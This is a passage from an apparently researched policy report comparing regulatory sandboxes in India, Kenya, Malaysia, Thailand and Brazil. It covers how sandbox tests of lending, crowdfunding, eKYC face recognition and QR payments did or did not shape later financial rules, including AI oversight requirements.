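In December 2024 the RBI appointed a committee on the responsible use of AI in finance. Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, chaired it, and its members included executives from HDFC Bank and Microsoft India. The RBI's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025) made 26 recommendations, including an "AI Innovation Sandbox" that would give developers computing power, ready-made AI models and financial data to build and check their products before release. Supervisors could watch how the models behaved. The committee stressed that this sandbox would not relax any regulations, and contrasted it with sandboxes that test products on real users. Firms that want to test with live customers or get regulatory relief would still apply to the RBI's existing sandbox.

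The proposal describes a shared laboratory more than a regulatory sandbox. It would give firms a test platform and data, which the RBI will not provide under its 2024 framework. It could also help supervisors learn about safety without putting customers at risk. A supervisor could run the same loan applications through several models and compare how often each one rejects women or rural applicants. But old loan records show repayment only for accepted applicants, so the trader lender would still need a live test.

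The committee's proposals for relief would apply outside any sandbox. It suggested easing compliance for AI services that bring excluded people into formal finance, such as automated lending of less than 100,000 rupees, and wrote that providers should be able to innovate "without fear of regulatory/ supervisory action". It paired this with safeguards against discrimination and predatory lending. But the same report lists credit decisions among the high-risk uses of AI, and even a loan small enough to limit the lender's losses can badly harm a poor borrower.

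The committee also argued that because AI systems are probabilistic, supervisors who punish every mistake will push developers to restrict their systems too much. It recommended that a lender's first failure should not automatically trigger full supervisory action if the lender has reported incidents, commissioned independent audits and tested its own system for weaknesses. The lender would get a chance to fix the problem, but would lose this leniency after repeated breaches, gross negligence or a failure to put things right. It would remain liable for customers' losses throughout.

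The proposal offers lenders leniency in exchange for information, and there is a good case for it. Lenders that expect a penalty for every error have a reason to hide errors, and the RBI could learn more about harm from incident reports than anyone else can learn from its sandbox announcements. But a sandbox test limits the number of customers and ends on a set date, while the committee proposed no limit on how many people a first failure may affect. If a faulty model wrongly refused 40,000 applicants before the lender noticed, that could count as one first-time failure. Liability would do little for applicants who never learned that the refusal was a mistake.

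The RBI has moved slowly on the sandbox and has not adopted the leniency. The committee wanted the AI sandbox running within a year, but in May 2026 the RBI was still assessing the report and planned only to "initiate steps" towards a sandbox by March 2027. It moved faster to bind lenders to stricter control of their models. In a June 2026 draft, it called for strong human oversight and the ability to shut down any AI model immediately, according to Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

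The RBI issued the final guidance on 3 December 2026. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* reports that lenders remain accountable for the results of every model they use, including those they buy. Staff must be able to override or deactivate an AI system, and a board committee must approve high-risk models. Lenders should also arrange independent validation even if the supplier provides a certificate or other assurance, so a bank that buys a sandbox-tested credit-scoring model would still have to get it checked. The RBI said more AI-specific requirements may follow but gave no timetable.

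## Kenya: testing products before the rules exist

Kenya's Capital Markets Authority, which regulates the country's securities markets and has a legal duty to develop them, opened its sandbox in March 2019. Firms that pass their tests can keep their customers and sign up more, operating under a letter while the authority writes the rules they will later have to follow. In India, successful firms must take their customers off the service because any regulatory relief ends with the test. Kenya's approach has made it easier to trace how tests led to rules than in India, but some firms have spent years operating on individual permission.

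The Capital Markets Authority's *Regulatory Sandbox Policy Guidance Note* (2019) reserves the sandbox for companies whose products existing law does not clearly cover. Applicants name the rules they want relaxed, and the Authority decides case by case whether to relax them. A test can last up to 12 months, or 24 if the early results are good and a particular risk needs more work. The Authority keeps test plans and results confidential by default, so outsiders rely on the summaries it chooses to share.

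### From 90 enquiries to nine exits

Business Daily's *CMA admits seven firms into innovation segment* (2021) reported that seven firms had entered by May 2021. The Standard's *Capital Markets Authority admits seven firms in regulatory sandbox* reported 24 applications. The Capital Markets Authority's *CMA Kenya Regulatory Sandbox Impact Report* (2024) lists 90 enquiries, 42 applications, 16 admissions, nine successful exits and seven discontinued tests up to mid-2024. The sandbox admitted 38 percent of applicants, which equals the average in the CGAP and World Bank survey, and 56 percent of those admitted exited successfully, which is close to India's rate.

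The Authority's figures for these totals are inconsistent. In the same document, its chief executive counts 15 admissions and adds that three firms were still testing, which would bring the total to 19. When Sycamore Capital left in January 2024, the Capital Markets Authority's *CMA graduates Sycamore Capital Limited from the Regulatory Sandbox* (2024) called it the 11th firm to leave, but five months later the Authority listed the January exit as the ninth. Nine is probably right, because the Authority's documents name exactly nine firms that left.

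The Capital Markets Authority also has a public list of admitted firms, which stops in December 2021. The table below combines it with later announcements.

| Firm | Admitted | Product tested | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innova | July 2019 | Reporting software for fund managers and regulators | Yes, date not published |
| Pezesha | July 2019 | Loans from investors to small businesses | October 2020, after 15 months |
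| Genghis Capital | July 2019 | Investment through the mobile-money service M-Pesa ("Mali") | Yes, date not published |
| Central Depository and Settlement Corporation | April 2020 | Screen-based lending of securities | Yes, but waiting for rules |
| Pyypl | June 2020 | Company debt issued on a blockchain | None recorded |
| Belrium | June 2020 | Identity checks on a blockchain | None recorded |
| Fourfront | September 2020 | Automated investment advice | Yes, date not published |
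| Moneto | May 2021 | App that pools small savings ("Chumz") | August 2022, after 15 months |
| Koa | May 2021 | App that pools small savings | None recorded |
| Sycamore | July 2021 | App that pools small savings ("Cashlet") | January 2024, after 30 months |
| Acorn | August 2021 | Small investments in student housing ("Vuka") | Yes, date not published |
| Waanzilishi (now Ndovu) | December 2021 | Automated investment advice | Yes, date not published |

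Most of these firms were start-ups, but the securities depository is a central part of the market, and Genghis Capital worked with the mobile operator Safaricom. Their product, Mali, accounted for more than 700,000 of the roughly 900,000 investors that six of the exited firms had signed up by spring 2024. The six held 2.7 billion Kenyan shillings (KES), or about KES 3,000 per investor. The Authority prefers to cite the KES 18 billion that the firms "mobilized", which includes money customers have since withdrawn.

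The Authority is more open about failure than the Reserve Bank of India. It turned away firms that had no contracts with the fund managers or mobile operators they depended on, firms with no plan for managing risk, and products that also fell under the banking or insurance regulators. It discontinued tests when firms changed their product halfway through, ran out of time or found no business case. It does not say which firms each reason applied to, and none of the reasons is harm to a customer.

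It also recorded no complaints, although firms must report complaints and incidents to it every month. But most of the surviving products put small savings into professionally managed funds, where problems may surface only when many people try to withdraw their money at the same time.

### Permission by letter

The guidance note still governed the sandbox, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026), a legal guide. It gives the Authority four options when a test ends: grant a licence, let the firm operate under a "letter of no objection" with conditions, adopt new rules based on the test, or refuse permission. The letter matters most when existing law has no suitable licence, because the firm can trade while the Authority writes new rules.

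The securities depository shows what can happen without such a letter. Its technology for lending securities passed the sandbox test, but the depository still could not use it. The list has the product "awaiting approval" of the rules on securities lending.

Sycamore did receive a letter. It spent 30 months in the sandbox, longer than the 24-month limit on testing, though it used part of that time to connect its systems to a new fund manager's. The Authority acknowledges that some firms overstayed.

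### Pezesha and the crowdfunding rules

Pezesha ran a website where investors could lend to small businesses by buying loan notes, a form of crowdfunding (raising money from many people online). Its test ran from July 2019 to July 2020 and met its objectives, according to Capital FM's *Pezesha Exits from the CMA Regulatory Sandbox* (2020). In October 2020 the Authority issued a letter of no objection. Khusoko's *Pezesha Africa Exits from the CMA Regulatory Sandbox* (2020) reported that this permission depended on the Authority finalising a framework for debt-based crowdfunding "in the medium term". The regulator therefore committed to writing rules when it let the firm leave the sandbox, which is stronger evidence of a link between the test and the rules than a later claim of credit.

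The Capital Markets Authority says it drew three lessons from the test. First, the legal status, assets, governance and credit risk of local small businesses differed from what it had expected of companies raising money from investors. Second, crowdfunding could overlap with digital lending. Third, it could be hard to tell who was really behind the money coming in. The Authority says it combined these lessons with the experience of regulators abroad.

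The rules took effect on 7 October 2022, and the text in Kenya Law's *The Capital Markets (Investment-Based Crowdfunding) Regulations* (2022) has provisions that answer each lesson:

- A business raising money must be a company with good governance and, unless it is a start-up, a two-year operating record.
- A business cannot raise money through a platform in order to lend it on.
- The platform must run background checks on investors as well as on the businesses they fund.

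Other provisions have no visible connection to Pezesha. An ordinary investor can put in at most KES 100,000 and has 48 hours to withdraw. A bank must hold investors' money because the platform may not handle it. The operator needs KES 5 million in share capital and at least KES 10 million in liquid capital (cash or assets it can quickly turn into cash). The rules also cover the sale of shares, although the Authority says they came from testing a single platform, which arranged loans.

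The test probably helped most in deciding who could borrow and what the platform had to check. No published evidence shows that it helped set the limits on investors or the capital requirement. The most useful results for setting those would have been how many borrowers defaulted and how much investors lost, but the Authority has published neither. For Pyypl, which tested a similar product, the Authority's list gives 228 investments worth KES 254,761 in total and average fees of 10 percent, but nothing on repayment.

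Pezesha had two years between its letter and the new rules, and the rules gave existing platforms another 12 months to get a licence. The Authority lists slow rule-making among the sandbox's problems because it holds back firms that have passed their tests. But the delay can also benefit a firm with a letter. Pezesha could operate on the open market for up to three years before it needed the new licence and the capital required to hold it. The Authority says that firms that have left the sandbox now come under the rules that followed their tests, but it gives no licence date for Pezesha.

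### A licence for savings apps

The strongest evidence for the sandbox is a licence for apps that connect small savers with investment funds. Kenyan funds had high minimum investments and slow paperwork. Apps such as Chumz pool deposits as small as KES 5 and pass them to a licensed fund manager. Four firms tested this model. The Authority says it observed how customers joined and left, how remote identity checks worked and what could go wrong when a middleman pools other people's money. It concluded that licensed fund managers and custodians had to stay involved to keep the money safe.

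In 2023 the Authority revised its rules on investment funds and created a licence for "intermediary service platform providers", a category that matches almost exactly what the four firms had tested. The conclusion about fund managers and custodians also counts as a modest piece of safety learning, because it identifies a way savers can lose money and how to prevent it. The Authority has not published how often anything went wrong in the tests.

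Moneto, the company behind Chumz, had about 9,000 customers and KES 15 million when it left the sandbox in August 2022. By March 2024 it had some 135,000 customers and KES 600 million. It did not receive this licence until May 2026, nearly four years after leaving, according to the Capital Markets Authority's *CMA Licenses two Intermediary Service Platform Providers* (2026). The Authority says it supervises and inspects firms after they leave the sandbox. But until the 2023 rules, a competitor outside the sandbox had no obvious way to get the same permission.

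The licence is now open to any qualifying firm, whereas at first only a few firms had permission to operate. In September 2025 the Authority licensed Jipay, a payments company that is not among the nine firms that passed a test. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2025) reported the decision alongside an approval for Sycamore's app.

The sandbox tests shaped the broader licensing rules of December 2025 less directly, through the 2023 rules. PwC's *Salient Features of the Capital Markets (Licensing Requirements) (General) Regulations, 2025* (2026) lists intermediary platforms among the new licence categories and attributes the overhaul to the growth of financial technology and the need to match international practice, without mentioning the sandbox. But the category already existed in the 2023 rules, and the new version extends it from investment funds to capital-markets products in general. A platform must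 now have a written agreement with a licensed firm that sets out who is liable for what, which is consistent with the lesson about fund managers.

The 2025 rules also bring automated investment advice under the licence for investment advisers, with a transition period that ends on 11 December 2026. Fourfront and Ndovu had both tested such products. The legal news site Mondaq describes the new definition as covering "automated, algorithm-driven investment advice", and the Authority used nearly the same words for Fourfront's product in its list. This is weak evidence that the tests shaped the rules, because the phrase is a common definition of the business and PwC finds that the requirements mirror Singapore's 2017 guidelines. The Authority has not published a comparison of the firms' automated advice with a human adviser's, like the one Singapore's regulator made for PolicyPal. Such a comparison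 would have been the most useful part of the record for anyone regulating AI.

The Authority's least convincing claim is that a test of pooled property investments led it to cut the minimum stake in a development trust from KES 5 million to KES 100,000. The test appears to be Acorn's Vuka, but Vuka's customers bought into an income trust, which owns student housing that already earns rent. A development trust pays for construction, and its investors can lose money if construction runs late or the building never finds tenants. Vuka could show that small investors wanted property, but not how they would fare in riskier development trusts.

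### The founder who came after the rules

Rodgers Okeyo Ochieng wanted to run what he called Kenya's first platform where investors could buy shares in small companies. In April 2024 he applied to the sandbox as a sole trader, and the Authority refused because the sandbox admits only companies. He applied again through a company in June. In July the Authority told him to apply for a crowdfunding licence instead, since the 2022 rules already covered his business. It turned down that application in August because he did not have KES 10 million in liquid capital, then a little under $80,000.

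The dispute reached the High Court in *Pitch Investors Limited v Capital Markets Authority* (Kenya Law, 2025). Ochieng's company, Pitch Investors, argued that the refusals were arbitrary and that the capital requirement reserved crowdfunding for the wealthy. It proposed insurance instead, or a capital requirement that rose with the platform's size. The Authority replied that only liquid capital gives investors direct and immediate protection.

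In April 2025 Justice Bahati Mwamuye dismissed the case. He found that the Authority had applied published criteria and had reasonably directed the company to seek a licence. He accepted that the capital requirement might keep some operators out, but held that it was proportionate to the risk of fraud and insolvency. He also held that Pitch had not shown that a milder rule would protect investors as well.

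The judge had other reasons to side with the regulator. Pitch had not been admitted to the sandbox, but it already had 1,744 registered users, and its website falsely said it was "regulated by the Capital Markets Authority of Kenya". The Authority had ordered Pitch to stop and told banks to freeze its accounts, and the court upheld both measures. A few months earlier, the Authority had complained that some firms used admission to the sandbox to raise money.

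Still, the capital requirement should have rested on better evidence. The court did not mention Pezesha's test in its judgment, although the Authority says the test informed these rules. It relied on general reasoning about financial markets. When the rules took effect, a fund manager needed only KES 5 million in liquid capital, though it also needed KES 10 million in shareholders' funds. A sandbox test could have let a small platform operate with less capital and a low cap on the money it raised. One test would not have settled the question, since platforms seldom collapse within a year, but it would have produced some evidence about the alternative Pitch had proposed.

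Pezesha and Pitch were both small crowdfunding platforms, but they were treated differently, mainly because Pezesha arrived before the rules. It could build its business without meeting the capital requirement, whereas Pitch had to meet it at once. This follows from reserving the sandbox for products that the law does not yet cover. Without that restriction, any firm could use a test to avoid a rule it disliked, but the restriction also means that the sandbox stops producing evidence about a rule as soon as the rule exists. One lawsuit cannot show how the Authority treated everyone it turned away, and by mid-2024 some 26 of the 42 applications had not led to admission.

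The Authority may be about to relax this approach for virtual assets such as cryptocurrencies. It used to turn away enquiries about cryptocurrency exchanges as outside its mandate. But in June 2026 one of its specialists presented the sandbox as a practical route for virtual-asset start-ups that face the capital and compliance demands of a proposed licence, according to TechTrends KE's *As Kenya's VASP Rules Take Shape* (2026). Unlike Pezesha, which entered when there was no capital requirement, these start-ups would enter with one already proposed. Unless the Authority uses their tests to decide how much capital is enough, the sandbox will mainly give them more time to find the money.

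## Malaysia and Thailand: remote identity checks and QR payments

The dates weaken the evidence from Malaysia and Thailand that sandboxes change rules, though people often cite both countries. The World Bank uses them to illustrate the survey finding that about half of regulators changed a rule after live tests. In Malaysia, banks and start-ups tested remote identity checks for new customers (eKYC), and the central bank later issued rules on such checks for the whole financial industry. But it issued its first rules on them within months of admitting its first firms to the sandbox. In Thailand, banks tested payments by QR code, a square barcode that customers scan with their phones, and QR payments soon spread across the country. But the central bank announced a national QR standard when only two banks had started testing.

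### Sandboxes with a theme

About 60 percent of the sandboxes in the World Bank's study accepted any kind of fintech product. The rest had a theme, such as insurance, payments or identity checks. A theme should help a regulator learn by letting it compare several firms' answers to the same question.

The UNSGSA FinTech Working Group and CCAF distinguish between sandboxes that test products and sandboxes that test policies. A product test succeeds when the product reaches the market, while a policy test ends with a decision to keep, revise or cancel a particular rule. Singapore's regulator is the leading advocate of policy testing. The two groups also saw signs that themed cohorts bring some policy testing into sandboxes designed for products.

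Some sandbox themes are too broad to be useful. In March 2020 Lithuania's central bank launched a sandbox for products built on blockchain, a type of shared digital ledger. Six of the 21 companies that registered qualified, with products ranging from identity checks to crowdfunding and share trading. These products share a technology but can harm customers in very different ways, so a good result for one is weak evidence about the others. An AI sandbox that tests a credit score alongside a medical chatbot would have the same problem.

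### From video calls to face recognition

Malaysian banks used to check new customers' identities in person, usually at a branch. Software that does this remotely has to confirm that the identity document is genuine, that the applicant's face matches it, and that the camera is seeing a live person instead of a photo or a mask. If it gets any of these wrong, a criminal can open an account in somebody else's name.

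MoneyMatch, a start-up that sends money abroad for individuals and small businesses, entered the sandbox of Bank Negara Malaysia (BNM), the central bank, in May 2017. At first its staff verified each client over several video calls. During the test it switched to another company's AI face-recognition software, according to the trade site Fintech News Malaysia. By April 2019, while still in the sandbox, it had moved more than 450 million ringgit (roughly $110 million) for thousands of customers, according to *MoneyMatch gets nod for digital remittance services* (The Star, 2019). In June 2019, after two years of testing, it became the first firm to complete the sandbox and received full approval for its remittance business, according to *MoneyMatch Announced As First To Graduate BNM’s Sandbox at MyFintechWeek* (Fong, 2019).

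The switch gave BNM a chance to compare human checks with AI checks at the same firm, much as Singapore's regulator compared PolicyPal's software with an insurance professional. The World Bank's account of the test includes neither such a comparison nor the number of impostors who got past each method.

BNM also ran a specialised track for remote identity checks, with a simpler application process. Two fintech companies and seven banks tested their systems in it. The World Bank discusses MoneyMatch under this track, although the company entered through the first general round. CGAP's *Bank Negara (Malaysia)* lists two partnerships between banks and technology companies among the sandbox's participants, including one between CIMB Bank and Paycasso Verify, which makes identity-checking software.

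### An error limit for an AI system

BNM published draft rules for banks, insurers and other financial institutions in December 2019, six months after MoneyMatch's exit, and the final policy on 30 June 2020. Institutions could choose their own combination of methods, including face recognition, video calls and database checks, according to The Star's *Bank Negara issues policy document on e-KYC* (2020). But systems that relied on AI or other predictive algorithms had to meet a measurable standard. *eKYC to Be Introduced to Banks Soon* (Fong, 2019) reported that the draft set a maximum "false acceptance rate" of 5 percent. An institution that exceeded it for three months in a row would have to tell BNM and propose further controls.

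Tookitaki, which sells compliance software to banks, describes the false acceptance rate as the share of fake attempts that the system accepts. Suppose 10,000 people apply for an account through a bank's app, and 200 of them are impostors. If the software stops 190 and accepts ten, the rate is 10 divided by 200, or 5 percent. The bank is just within the limit, and only one application in a thousand has produced a fraudulent account.

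The denominator matters because if the bank divided by all 10,000 applicants, software that accepted all 200 impostors would score 2 percent and pass. The rate also leaves out genuine customers whom the software rejects. Software that rejected everybody would score a perfect zero, so a bank could meet the limit by making its checks stricter and refusing more people whose faces or documents the software reads badly. A regulator that cared about access to banking would also need to measure wrongful rejections.

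Still, this is the nearest fintech precedent for learning about an AI system's safety. The rule limits how often a specific failure may happen and sets out what firms must do when they exceed the limit. None of the Indian or Kenyan rules that followed sandbox tests includes such a limit.

There is no public evidence that the 5 percent came from the tests. The number was already in the draft, and neither Fong's report nor the World Bank's study explains why BNM chose it. BNM came closest to claiming a link in its 2019 annual report. According to Focus Malaysia's *Fintech sandbox to stay as new solutions testing channel, says BNM* (2020), BNM credited the sandbox with helping it use evidence to calibrate its policies, but did not say which policies.

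The number would also have been hard to get from live tests, because when the software accepts an impostor, the firm's records show an ordinary new customer. Someone has to recheck accounts by hand or stage fake applications to find the mistakes, and it is not clear whether any of the nine participants did this.

BNM now collects the kind of data it never published from the sandbox. Its revised policy, issued in April 2024, requires institutions using AI for these checks to record their systems' performance every month and send BNM the records twice a year, according to Skrine's *Bank Negara Malaysia issues revised policy document on e-KYC for financial institutions*. Outside assessors must examine the software's document checks, face matching and detection of live people. Institutions must review those assessments at least every three years and whenever the system changes materially. The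 5 percent limit is still in force, and Tookitaki notes that BNM can take enforcement action if an institution's rate stays above it and the board has not dealt with the problem.

In the same revision, BNM added alternatives to a fraud safeguard that people without bank accounts could not use. The safeguard had new customers transfer money from an account they already held at another bank.

### Whether the tests caused Malaysia's rules

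BNM was working on rules for remote checks from the start. In October 2017, when a second group of firms brought identity-checking products into the sandbox, Fintech News Malaysia already expected eKYC standards by the end of the year. BNM introduced remote checks for individual remittance customers in 2017 and extended them to money changers in 2019 (Richard M., 2021, *BNM Issues New Policy For Remote Corporate Customer Onboarding*). When the remittance rules came out, MoneyMatch had been testing for about half a year at most.

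Those early rules were cautious. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, they required customers to have an account with a licensed Malaysian bank and let them send no more than 30,000 ringgit a day. Foreign workers could send only 5,000 ringgit a month, and only to recipients they had registered in advance. Because a bank had already identified these customers, a mistake in the remote check was less dangerous than it would be for a new bank account. BNM learned from gradually relaxing its rules as well as from the sandbox, and the published record does not show how much it learned from each.

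BNM was also preparing to license digital banks, which gave it another reason to write rules for banks. Fong wrote that his publication had expected the eKYC draft to come out before the digital-bank framework, which was due the same month. Digital banks have no branches where they can check customers' identities in person, so BNM would have needed rules on remote checks even without a sandbox.

CGAP suggested that Malaysia's tests may have informed a reform without starting it. It probably meant the remittance and money-changing rules, because it seems to have been writing in mid-2019, before the draft rules for banks. Later evidence supports the same interpretation of the bank rules. The tests could have influenced details such as the safeguards or the choice of what to measure, but BNM has not shown which details they influenced.

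### Thailand tested a standard it already had

The Thai QR project began outside the sandbox. On 9 May 2017, three card networks launched an initiative to develop a common QR code for Thailand by the third quarter of that year, according to UnionPay International (2017), one of the three. A common code lets a shop display a single code for customers of every bank.

Siam Commercial Bank and Kasikornbank started testing QR payments in the Bank of Thailand's sandbox in August 2017. On 30 August, the central bank's governor announced that five international card networks and Thailand's payment companies had agreed on a QR code standard. In the speech, *Collaboration on Adopting Standardized QR Code for e-Payment*, Santiprabhob (2017) said that two banks were testing and six were still applying. The tests are unlikely to have shaped the standard, since it was finished before most of the banks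 had entered the sandbox.

The World Bank nevertheless credits the sandbox with helping the Bank of Thailand develop common standards. But according to the Bank of Thailand's own announcement, in Finextra's *Five banks exit Thai regulatory sandbox with QR payment codes*, the central bank and the industry developed the standard before eight institutions tested payments that used it. The tests may have led to later changes in the technical or business rules, but the announcement does not mention any.

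The tests checked whether each bank was ready to offer the service. The banks had to show they could process many transactions in a set time and cope with disruptions, according to VOV's *BoT allows 5 banks to operate e-payment QR codes*. The Bank of Thailand also looked at security, consumer protection, and whether branches and call centres were ready to help customers. On 13 November 2017 it let five of the eight institutions offer QR payments to the public: Kasikornbank, Siam Commercial Bank, Krungthai Bank, Bangkok Bank and the Government Savings Bank. Bank of Ayudhya and TMB Bank followed later.

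Siam Commercial Bank had hoped to leave the sandbox in October and sign up 200,000 merchants by the end of the year. It halved that target because the test was taking longer than expected, according to Bangkok Post's *SCB tempers QR customer expectations*. In Bangkok Post's *BAY, TMB QR services unleashed from sandbox*, a Bank of Ayudhya executive said that the five banks approved earlier would probably benefit from going first, since many merchants had already signed up with them.

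### Why QR payments spread

QR payments grew quickly after the first exits. The standard code reached a million merchants in less than six months, according to a presentation by Manoonkunchai that the International Monetary Fund published. By the end of 2019, more than 3.7 million merchants accepted QR payments, compared with 140,000 that accepted cards.

Most of this growth probably had little to do with the sandbox. The new payments ran on PromptPay, a national system for transferring money between banks. PromptPay already had 32 million registrations in August 2017, and by the end of 2019 it had 49.7 million and handled an average of 9.6 million transactions a day. Mobile payments had doubled in the year before the launch, according to Santiprabhob. A food stall could accept the new payments by displaying a printed code, without paying for a card terminal.

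The World Bank acknowledges that the QR project's success depended on PromptPay. A country without such a system could copy Thailand's sandbox and still have nothing for the QR codes to connect to. The tests may have helped by catching faults before the launch, since merchants who lost payments in the first few weeks might have gone back to cash. But the Bank of Thailand did not state in its announcement how many faults the banks found.

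### What the tests had in common

BNM needed to know whether software could tell a genuine applicant from an impostor, and the Bank of Thailand needed to know whether banks could process payments reliably in a common format. Both questions were narrow, and the regulators could measure the answers as an error rate or as the share of payments that go through. Because several firms tested the same thing, a regulator could tell a problem with one bank's software from a problem with the whole idea. Both central banks could also act on the results without waiting for new legislation. The need to wait for legislation was one of Morocco's reasons for deciding against a sandbox.

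Pezesha's test in Kenya also led to rules that the regulator could write itself, but no other firm was testing the same model. India's sandbox organized its cohorts by theme, but a firm could enter without challenging any rule.

A sandbox with these features will not necessarily produce a rule change, because the regulator may have decided on the change before it designed the test. A regulator that has already decided to allow remote identity checks knows what to ask, which firms to invite and which document the results should go into, so the test is easier to design and the new rule is almost certain to follow. To show that a test had mattered, the regulator would have to publish its plans before the test and what it changed afterwards. Neither central bank appears to have done so.

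These conditions also favoured large institutions. All seven Thai institutions known to have received approval were banks, and so were seven of the nine participants in Malaysia's specialised track. That makes sense for services that the whole banking system will use, but neither case therefore provides much evidence about start-ups that the rules had kept out.

### The two sandboxes since then

In 2024, BNM simplified entry to its sandbox for all applicants and added a "Green Lane" for financial institutions with a good record of managing risk (Ali, 2024, *Opening remarks*). An institution in the Green Lane passes one assessment and can then register any number of tests with shorter approval times. BNM received 11 standard applications and three for the Green Lane that year. Its deputy governor, Zahid (2025), called this a significant increase in a speech, *Next-generation fintech ecosystem*,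 but most of India's cohorts attracted more than 14 applications. Zahid also said that sandbox tests had informed new frameworks, including the licence for digital insurers, and that BNM supported tests of AI and of models that estimate people's income.

The Green Lane round that opened in July 2026 allows tests with up to 20,000 customers over 12 months, according to Fintech News Malaysia's *BNM Opens Latest Green Lane Sandbox Application Round Until 31 July* (2026). If a product seriously harms one customer in a thousand, a test with 20,000 customers should produce about 20 cases, enough for BNM to notice if firms look for them. But BNM vets the institution more thoroughly than each new product, and participants no longer have to work on the same problem. Fintech companies cannot apply to the Green Lane directly, so they must use the standard track or find an eligible partner. For investment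 products, another option is the sandbox run by Malaysia's securities regulator, which chose six participants for its first cohort in November 2025, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Announces First Cohort of Regulatory Sandbox Participants* (2025).

Thailand has made sandbox testing compulsory for some services. According to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, the Bank of Thailand now has three types of sandbox, and a licensed firm must go through one of them, the Regulatory Sandbox, before launching anything that could become a standard for the financial sector. Tilleke & Gibbins gives QR payments as the main example. A bank launching such a service has to enter the sandbox even if it doesn't want relief from any rule.

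## Brazil and Mexico: large firms in one sandbox, few applicants in the other

Banks dominated the Thai and Malaysian tests. Brazil's central bank invited almost any kind of financial product into its sandbox, but three of the seven firms it admitted in 2021 were also large: Itaucard, the credit-card arm of the bank Itaú; the American bank JP Morgan; and Mercado Pago, the payments arm of the online marketplace Mercado Libre. The central bank turned down the other 45 applications. Mexico wrote a sandbox into its fintech law in 2018 but had admitted no firms by March 2026. Both cases help show what it costs to enter a sandbox and whether a start-up can afford it.

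### How 52 applications became seven

Brazil's central bank took applications between 22 February and 19 March 2021. Its nine priority themes included rural credit, foreign exchange and Pix, the instant-payment system it had launched a few months earlier. A committee of seven department heads chose the firms. Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão Sandbox Regulatório* (2022) accounts in broad terms for all 52 applications, which is more than India's or Kenya's regulator has published.

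The bank's lawyers examined 13 projects that used crypto-assets and found five outside its remit. According to the report's summary, the committee dropped another 24 because they were not innovative or did not need relief from the bank's rules. The record of the April 2021 meeting gives different reasons for what seem to be the same 24 rejections: 18 failed the entry criteria, five offered account-information services that the bank had no power to regulate, and one arrived late. Of the 23 remaining projects, the committee rejected 16, for reasons such as missing documents and weak controls against money laundering.

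The bank therefore admitted 13 percent of applicants, compared with 28 percent in India and 38 percent in Kenya. It had planned for up to ten projects and could have raised that limit by half, but at least three of the ten places stayed empty, so the low rate was not due to lack of space and no start-up lost its place to JP Morgan. Rejected firms could appeal, but the committee rejected every appeal the report records.

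The central bank would not relax the money-laundering rules for anybody, and six of the 13 projects its supervisors checked failed to meet them. Applicants also had to show where the project's money came from, prove that their owners and managers had clean reputations, and submit a plan for winding the project down. These are reasonable demands on a firm that will handle other people's money. But a large bank already employs people who do this work, while a start-up has to pay for it before it has any customers.

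### The products and the rules in their way

By August 2022, more than eight months into the cycle (the bank's word for a cohort), the projects stood as follows.

| Firm | Product | Rule in the way | Position in August 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itaucard | Credit-card purchases through Pix, in full or in instalments | None named | Hoped for first customers in late 2022 |
| Mercado Pago | Cash deposits at partner shops | Cash could enter a payment account only through a payment slip | Adapting its app to money-laundering rules |
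| Himov | Home-backed loans for older people, repaid in one sum | None named | Choosing partners and a way to lend |
| JP Morgan | Instant currency exchange between financial institutions on a blockchain | Trades had to pass through a clearing or settlement provider | Studying the technology and foreign rules |
| OTC | Platform for issuing and trading bank credit notes | Firms had to register trades with an authorised body | Waiting for decisions on settlement and monitoring |
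| Inco | A similar platform for customers of its peer-to-peer lending service | Same as OTC | Same as OTC, and still choosing its technology |
| Iupi | Temporary accounts that hold a payment until both sides meet agreed conditions | None named | Had not started by July |

Mercado Pago's project comes closest to the financial inclusion that many sandboxes are meant to deliver. To deposit cash earnings in a Mercado Pago account, customers had to pay a slip at a bank branch or through a banking agent. In the test, they could hand the money to a partner shop. Because cash is hard to trace, the company had to rework its app to satisfy the money-laundering rules before it could accept any.

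JP Morgan's project, listed at admission as "JPM Coin", had no retail customers. It was for institutions that already had permission to trade foreign currency. The sandbox let them exchange reserves directly, without a clearing house or settlement provider, though they still had to record the trades in the central bank's system during its normal hours. A test could show the central bank whether the technology was reliable and perhaps whether the provider was still needed, but it would reveal little about risks to ordinary people.

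OTC and Inco wanted to let investors trade bank credit notes, which are borrowers' written promises to repay a loan. Firms ordinarily have to register these trades with a body authorised by the central bank. The central bank wrote that blockchain records would "in theory" provide the same security, which is a regulatory hypothesis of the kind Jeník and Duff recommend. It could have tested this by comparing the blockchain records with an ordinary registry. It could also have compared the two firms' results, since they were the only ones in the cycle with nearly the same product.

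### A test year without tests

The cycle began on 6 December 2021 and was due to last a year. No firm could start until the committee had approved its wind-down plan, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Comunicação Nº 003, de 25 de novembro de 2021* (2021). Within weeks the committee concluded that no firm would be ready in the first half of 2022. By mid-July no firm had signalled a start, and in August the most advanced firms hoped to reach customers by December, when the cycle was due to end.

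The firms caused some of the delay. Himov was still looking for partners, and JP Morgan had to fit the technology into its global and Brazilian systems. But the central bank had also admitted OTC and Inco before deciding how they should settle trades or how it would monitor them. An AI sandbox can lose time in the same way. According to a Brazilian government report, the team testing AI for Brazil's data protection authority was still preparing forms for participating firms in March 2026.

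The rules allowed one extension, to December 2023, but some projects got until December 2024, three years after the one-year cycle began. In Kenya and Rwanda, long stays let firms keep trading under temporary permission. The extra time may have helped firms less in Brazil, because a firm doesn't benefit from a relaxed rule until it starts operating. The central bank does not appear to have published when each firm began serving customers, so it is unclear whether the extensions prolonged relief or made up for late starts.

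It also does not seem to have published a final report or opened a second cycle. The committee must report every year, but the only report found ends in August 2022, before any test had begun. The public can therefore learn less about exits from Brazil's sandbox than about exits from India's, where it can at least see which products passed.

### What officials worried about

The committee published notes of its meetings, and 28 of them show what troubled the officials. One question was whether a firm had to need regulatory relief to take part. The committee asked the bank's lawyers in July 2021, almost four months after applications had closed. In its own discussion, it leaned towards treating relief as an extra, since the core of the scheme was an innovative business model within the bank's remit. That test is looser than the FCA's need criterion and makes it easier for a firm to enter mainly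 for publicity or closeness to the regulator.

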